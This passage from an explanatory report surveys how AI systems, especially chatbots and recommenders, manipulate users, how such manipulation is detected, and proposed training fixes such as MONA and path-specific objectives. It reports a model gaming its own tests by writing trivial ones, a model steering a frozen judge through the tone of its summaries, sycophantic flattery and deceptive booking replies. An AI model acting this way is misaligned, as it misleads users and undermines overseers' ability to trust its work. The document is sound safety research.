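The ban on subliminal techniques might also cover such systems, because the word "purposefully" doesn't apply to that ban. In the narrow sense, these techniques use stimuli that people don't consciously perceive, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice. Franklin and colleagues favour a broader definition, which also includes influence that people notice without understanding how it works or how it affects their decisions. Many feeds could meet that condition. But even this definition describes techniques that "aim" to influence behaviour, so someone still has to decide whose aim counts.

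The requirement of significant harm also limits the ban. A feed that makes people slightly angrier about politics probably doesn't harm any one user enough to qualify, although the rule also covers harm to groups. Franklin and colleagues identify another gap, since the rule covers distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. If a recommender gradually gives someone a taste for gambling videos, the harm may come much later, when he starts to gamble, and may be hard to trace back to the recommender. They therefore propose that the Act cover preferences too.

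### Who chose the score

Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, whether or not we say the systems have intentions. This separates two questions that people tend to combine when they use the word "manipulation": whether a system reliably exploits people, and whether anyone is to blame. We can answer the first by studying what the system does and why the behaviour persists. Blame depends on what people chose, what they could have foreseen and what they did after they found out.

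The orchid raises only the first issue, because nobody chose reproduction as its score. But somebody at X chose to weight replies far more than likes. That person may not have thought about insults, but could have foreseen that people often reply to posts they object to. Similarly, a sales manager who pays staff only for signed contracts is partly responsible for the pressure they put on customers, even if she never told them to.

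Good intentions don't remove this responsibility, but they can affect how much blame someone deserves. The company behind the Chinese video app's bedtime campaign meant well and could hardly have predicted that night use would rise. It would deserve more blame if it ran the same campaign again after seeing the results.

A rule that requires intent discourages companies from investigating how their systems work, because what they learn could be used against them in court. Considering only effects gives them a reason to investigate, but it can also punish a company for effects it had no way of knowing about. Baron's idea of recklessness suggests a compromise, in which a company is liable if it ignores a risk it knew about or could easily have discovered.

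Regulators might not need to agree on what manipulation is before they adopt such a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a legal right against manipulation in 2025 and argued that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. The choice between intent and recklessness would still affect real cases. The expert testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o are weak evidence that OpenAI intended to manipulate anyone, but they would be relevant to whether it was reckless.

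## How can manipulation without a model of the target be detected and prevented?

A rule against recklessness depends on what a company could easily have discovered about its own system. It could check whether the system understands people well or look for signs that it intends to mislead them. Neither check would catch the simulated blocker that won by lying down, because the blocker had no understanding of the runner and no plan. Measuring what a system does to people can catch this kind of manipulator, but it costs more and may produce results only after the system has affected someone.

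| Check | Policy that persists because it worked | Behavioural model | Associative theory of mind | Causal theory of mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory-of-mind tests | Cannot reveal it | Cannot reveal it | Sometimes, if learned rules give the right answers | Yes, if the test draws the ability out |
| Search for intent in reasoning or activations | Finds no plan | May find a forecast of the response | May find a label such as "anxious" | May find a plan, if researchers can read it |
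| Scripted behavioural tests | Yes, if a script contains the trigger | Yes, but it may choose other tricks with real users | Yes, if a script contains the cues | Partly, since it can work out tricks that no script invites |
| Measured effects on people | Yes, if the effect is large enough | Yes, if the effect is large enough | Yes, if the effect is large enough | Yes, if the effect is large enough |

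### What a theory-of-mind score is good for

In MindGames, o3 did badly when it had to find out what a rational bot knew and wanted, but it won about half its games against people in the same condition. A developer who saw only the bot results might have concluded that o3 couldn't manipulate strangers. A low score on such a test is evidence that a system can't work out what its target knows and wants, but the system may not need to do that to manipulate people.

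The score can also be too low, as it was when GPT-5 failed questions about false beliefs that it could create through its actions.

The scores still matter because they help predict how a system would manipulate people. The program that wrote renewal emails needed thousands of customers and left a record of every version that failed, so someone reading the logs might have noticed the threat while it was spreading. A system with a good causal theory of mind might talk one person into something on the first attempt. Developers should therefore rely less on catching problems after release as scores rise. A high score doesn't show that a system is manipulative, though, since a good counsellor needs the same ability.

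### Looking for intent

Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or use probes to examine its internal representations. If the model has a plan to mislead someone, either method might find it. But the chatbot whose reasoning Williams and colleagues studied nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user, so a search for openly harmful motives would have missed most of those answers.

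Probes can also raise false alarms. For example, a tutoring program may represent a student as anxious and respond by slowing down. To show that a system exploits a weakness, researchers have to establish both that it represents the weakness and how it uses that representation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat interface that warns users about manipulative tactics. The researchers first tried to identify these tactics from the text of the conversation. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a language model labelled the replies, its agreement with the two researchers was only between 0.01 and 0.11.

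The team then tried a different approach, instructing the manipulative chatbot to choose a tactic and a hidden incentive before writing each reply, and displaying its choice in the interface. This works well in an experiment, but it requires a manipulator that plans and records its plan. A chatbot that gradually learned to flatter because flattery earned approval may have no plan to display.

### Scripted tests

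A scripted test puts a model in prepared situations and scores its behavior, so it can reveal a manipulative habit whether or not the model understands the person it is manipulating. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes several such tests, including DarkBench, which checks for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and tricks to keep users talking, and PersuSafety, which checks whether a model refuses to carry out unethical persuasion.

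A scripted test can detect manipulation only if the script contains whatever triggers it. Suppose a chatbot encourages gambling only in the 2% of users who reward it for doing so. If testers write 100 scripts about users chosen at random, there is a 13% chance that none of them involves such a user. If only one user in 1,000 is susceptible, the chance is 90%. Testers can do better by writing scripts in pairs that differ in a single detail, such as whether the user seems dependent on the chatbot. But they have to think of the detail, and few would have thought to vary whether the user likes red.

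Some tests replace the script with a simulated user who responds to the model. Akbulut and colleagues used both simulated and real people in conversations about public policy. When they told the model to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated people contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. They think this is probably because simulated people converse differently. The simulations also allowed harsher instructions than would have been acceptable with real participants, which may account for some of the gap.

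A scripted test also can't show whether a manipulative message would work. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes her mind or behaviour in response.

### Measuring effects on people

In a *randomised holdout*, a company withholds a feature from randomly chosen users and compares them with the users who have it. The bedtime campaign on the Chinese video app used this design, so the researchers could detect its effect without knowing in advance what the recommender would learn from the reminders.

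Holdouts are much less effective at detecting harm to a small group. Suppose the gambling chatbot raises the share of susceptible users who gamble in a given month from 5% to 15%, while everyone else stays at 5%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall rate rises only to 5.2%. By the formula used for the renewal emails, the company would need about 190,000 people in each group to detect this increase. If it could identify the susceptible users beforehand, it would need only about 140 of them in each group. A company should therefore compare results separately for people who seem vulnerable, though it may not know which traits to look for.

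Holdouts usually measure what people do. To measure what people think, researchers can ask them before and after a conversation. This method also needs a comparison group, because people's opinions shift when they simply read or think about a subject. In the public policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, 46% of people who started on the opposite side from the AI's goal switched sides after talking to it, but 31% of people who only read a set of one-sided cards also switched.

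*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of how far a company could change people if it chose to. *Performative power* is the largest average change in users that any of the company's available actions would cause:

P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[d(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here N is the number of users and f is an action, such as a new ranking rule. z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the company took action f. The function d measures the difference between the two, E averages over chance, and the sum runs over all users. An investigator chooses what z records, such as the time a user spends on radical videos.

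Because d counts changes in either direction, opposite effects do not cancel. If a new ranking would raise one person's viewing of political videos from 10 minutes a day to 20 and lower another's from 10 to 0, average viewing would stay the same, but performative power would be at least 10 minutes. An ordinary experiment compares the averages of two groups, so it could miss these changes. Experiments therefore usually give a lower bound on performative power.

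Hardt and colleagues calculated one such bound from an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advert in the top position instead of the second raised clicks per showing by 0.0048, a 21% increase from the second position's average of about 0.023. The calculation assumes that the adverts one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on.

Outsiders can also run the experiment. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with adverts or shopping boxes, the reduction reached 66% on searches where such elements normally appear.

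An investigator can measure all this without knowing what the company wants or how its algorithm works, so the method applies to every grade of manipulator. A low figure is also somewhat reassuring, because Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power can't gain much more by steering people than by learning from how they already behave. Their proof covers only firms that want accurate predictions, and it relies on some technical assumptions.

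A high figure is harder to interpret, because a search engine uses the same power when it moves a fraudulent shop from first place to third as when it demotes an honest competitor. Hardt and colleagues say that further argument is needed to show that the power causes harm. The search experiment also measured clicks made within moments of seeing the results. An investigator studying manipulation would want to know what people believed, bought or regretted some months later.

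### How Google DeepMind tests its models

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, have published the most detailed account of how a large developer tests for harmful manipulation. They ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Google had already published some of the results in documents released with the model. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related concepts in public documents, but Akbulut and colleagues say standards for testing it are still at an early stage.

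Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and rated their view from 0 to 100. They then either read cards that favoured one side or had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive or make things up in the other. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

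Among people who began on the opposite side from the one the cards or the AI favoured, the following shares switched:

| Subject | Read cards | Talked to AI with a hidden goal | Talked to AI also told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI did much better than the cards on investment and somewhat better on policy. On supplements it did significantly better only when told to manipulate. The cards for supplements were supposed reviews from other users, which may have been unusually convincing. Participants also found the AI less helpful and more repetitive on this subject, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about health.

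A language model searched Gemini's policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, yet there was almost no difference in how many people switched sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory, and Gemini may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting. Still, a developer who only counted tactics would have a poor measure of the model's influence.

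People were less willing to spend money than to change their minds. On policy, about 15% of those who talked to the AI gave up part of their bonus for an organisation that shared the AI's goal, compared with 12% of those who read the cards, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On investment, 60 to 62% of those who talked to the AI staked part of a bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems harmless in one country may need to be tested again in another.

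The main weakness is the comparison with cards. In a conversation, people can get their questions answered and may pay closer attention, so some of the difference probably came from good explanations. The researchers recognise this and call what they measured "persuasive efficacy". Testing a third version of the AI, open about its goal and limited to sound arguments, would help separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

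Gemini tried to persuade people because the researchers told it to, but experiments like this can miss manipulation learned from feedback. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users will do so without being told, so a developer should also test the finished model with no hidden goal and compare it with a version from before the feedback training. The tests should measure users' mistakes and regrets, as well as movement towards a goal that the testers chose. Even then, the experiments can't reproduce the "significant harm" that the EU's prohibition requires, because deliberately causing it would be unethical.

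### Warning people during the conversation

To test their warning interface, Smith and colleagues had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as steering the person towards risky financial decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. The interface then labelled suspect replies, and these participants could click to see the tactic, the words that used it and the incentive behind it.

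People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved 3.3 points, 78% less. This is a large effect for a few labels, and it occurred even though about 40% of the messages these participants sent, counting those from before the notice, showed no resistance.

The experiment couldn't show whether the interface would also make people reject good advice, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Some of the effect may have come from the opening notice alone, which a company could attach to any chatbot. Researchers could test both possibilities by adding an honest chatbot and a version with labels on randomly chosen replies. The labels' accuracy also depended on access to the manipulator's plan. A product that relied on the text alone would, for now, probably attach many labels to the wrong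 replies.

The interface lowered people's belief that the chatbot meant well more than it lowered their intention to follow its advice. Someone may know that a salesman is manipulating her and still buy the car. A company that could detect manipulation well enough to label it could also rewrite or block the reply, which would protect people who ignore labels.

### Penalising changes in what people want

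A developer can also try to change what a system gains from manipulating people. For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how each one would shift users' preferences and penalising unwanted shifts. They tested each new recommender on a learned model of users, and compared the resulting preferences with the users' initial preferences and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

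The new training objective summed three quantities with equal weight: ordinary engagement, how much the same recommendations would have appealed to the user if she had kept her initial preferences, and how much they would have appealed to her if her preferences had developed as they would under random recommendations. A recommender can't do well on this sum just by giving people a new taste and then satisfying it.

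| Long-horizon recommender | Engagement | Appeal under initial preferences | Appeal under random-recommendation preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Engagement fell by 30% and was 8% lower than for a short-horizon recommender without a penalty, which scored 5.71. That would be a large loss for a company that competes for people's time. The recommender was trained to improve the measures in the last two columns, so their improvement shows that the method can change behaviour, but not that real users would be better off.

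These figures come from a recommender trained directly on the simulated users. It did nearly as well when trained on the learned model of those users, as a company would have to do. The learned model was less reliable for detecting manipulation. It overestimated the total score of the unpenalised recommender, the one that most needed flagging, at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, though it still ranked the penalised version higher. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which is harder to justify for real people than for simulated ones.

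### What would have happened anyway?

To penalise a recommender for changing a user, a company has to decide how that user would have changed without it. Suppose a teenager's interest in jazz rises from 20 to 60 on some scale during a year on a music service. It would have risen to 35 with random recommendations, and to 50 with only her friends' playlists. The service's influence is then 40 points measured against her starting interest, 25 against random recommendations, or 10 against her friends' playlists.

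Using her initial preferences as the baseline penalizes even the changes that come with growing up. A strong penalty would reward the service for keeping her tastes as they were, which is also a way of influencing her. Carroll and colleagues call random recommendations an approximation to "natural" change, but people don't discover music through a random stream of songs. They describe both comparisons as ways of identifying changes that are probably safe. A recommender that departs far from them deserves a closer look, even though some of the changes it causes may be good.

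The same difficulty applies to chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage might otherwise have asked her sister, read a forum or done nothing. An experiment can compare the chatbot with any of these alternatives, but it can't determine which comparison is the right one.

### Removing the reward for changing people

A penalty on preference shifts still asks the developer to put a value on them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid this. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to cause harm by deliberately changing it. Someone's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores each action as though the delicate part had developed in the way it would have under some default action. The ordinary objective and the new one are:

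ordinary: reward(a, Z_a)

path-specific: reward(a, Z_d)

Here a is the action, Z_a is the delicate state that results from it, and Z_d is the state that would have resulted from the default action d. Changing the user no longer raises the score, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on her preferences.

A recommender can show a left-leaning user seven right-wing articles, which annoy her and make her click on more of the left-wing articles that follow. Under the ordinary objective, this gets about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for showing her only left-wing articles. A path-specific objective instead counts clicks as if her preferences had stayed at their starting point. The seven right-wing articles still get 0.7 clicks, but the other 23 get only 9.2, at her initial click rate of 40%. The total of 9.9 is less than 12, so the objective no longer rewards annoying her.

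The system can still respond to changes that it didn't seek. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path by a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long way round and gets 1. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path. (It doesn't help them out, since nobody put that in its reward.)

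Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. Readers' interests drifted less, predictions were about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. A system trained this way can still change people even though it isn't rewarded for doing so, so the method is safe only if untargeted influence is unlikely to do harm.

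The developer also has to decide which parts of the user to protect. In the simulation, the researchers protected readers' interests but not their loyalty to the site, on the view that a site may fairly win loyalty with good service. The developer of a gambling app could make the same argument about daily visits. For effects more than one step ahead, a developer also can't determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate state, and so has to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions about how users change.

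### Short horizons and an overseer's approval

Training a recommender only on immediate reactions removes much of the incentive to change people over time, but a system that never looks ahead is of little use for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed getting the foresight from an overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system maximises

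immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's judgement, made before seeing any results, of how useful the action will be later. An ordinary long-horizon learner would add up the rewards that actually follow. The MONA learner gets no credit for them, so it has no reason to take a step whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. It received one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so almost any code would pass. It earned a high measured reward even though its code was bad. MONA kept the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the later success of the code. The model then earned less measured reward, but the researchers confirmed with separate tests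 that it wrote better code.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary. Nationality was set up to predict the right answer perfectly, but the model wasn't supposed to use it. MONA prevented the model from using nationality when the approval came from a judgement of the summary alone. But when the approval came from scoring the decision a frozen copy of the decision-maker made from the summary, the model learned by trial and error to influence that copy by making the tone of its summaries more or less favourable according to nationality.

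The drawback of MONA is that the system can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake until later in the game. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended it mainly for much more capable ones whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

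A larger problem with using MONA against manipulation is that many tricks take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns approval immediately. MONA probably wouldn't have stopped most of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed in conversations of one or two turns. The system also keeps an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. An overseer can also approve a harmful step for an innocent reason. For example, an editor might welcome the seven right-wing articles as balanced coverage, but they would annoy the reader just as much.

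### Later feedback and other judges

A one-step lie often works because people give their rating before they learn the truth. The simulated travellers rated the booking chatbot before they could find out that they had no ticket, and a rating after the day of departure would have been very different. Waiting that long is slow, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to simulate the outcome instead and show it to the raters. Farquhar and colleagues are wary of this proposal because rewarding outcomes brought the problem back in the loan experiment.

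Both sides may be right about different systems. A chatbot that gives a single answer about a booking has few chances to prepare a later trick, so feedback after the outcome should do more good than harm. An agent that works on a task for a week has many such chances, so it may be safer to have an overseer judge each step. In either case, feedback after the outcome can't help if the person never learns what she lost, like a traveller whom the chatbot talked out of her trip.

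A developer could instead take feedback from someone who isn't in the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried using a second model to filter out harmful conversations, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Hired evaluators don't personally want to be flattered, but they too can approve of convincing errors.

Krueger and colleagues suggested regularly moving each learner to a different group of users, so that it would seldom benefit from having changed the previous group. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the simulated news site, readers' interests drifted more slowly at first but later drifted further. The moves also made the learners' predictions more accurate, which led the site to show people more of the same.

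Everitt and colleagues proposed another approach, which is to learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it and use the frozen copy to compute the rewards. Nothing the system does to the user can change the copy, so it has no incentive to influence her preferences. But a system optimized against the copy for long enough may find and exploit its errors. The copy also goes out of date as the user changes. Retraining it on her recent behaviour would correct some of these errors, but it would also allow the system to gain reward from having changed her.
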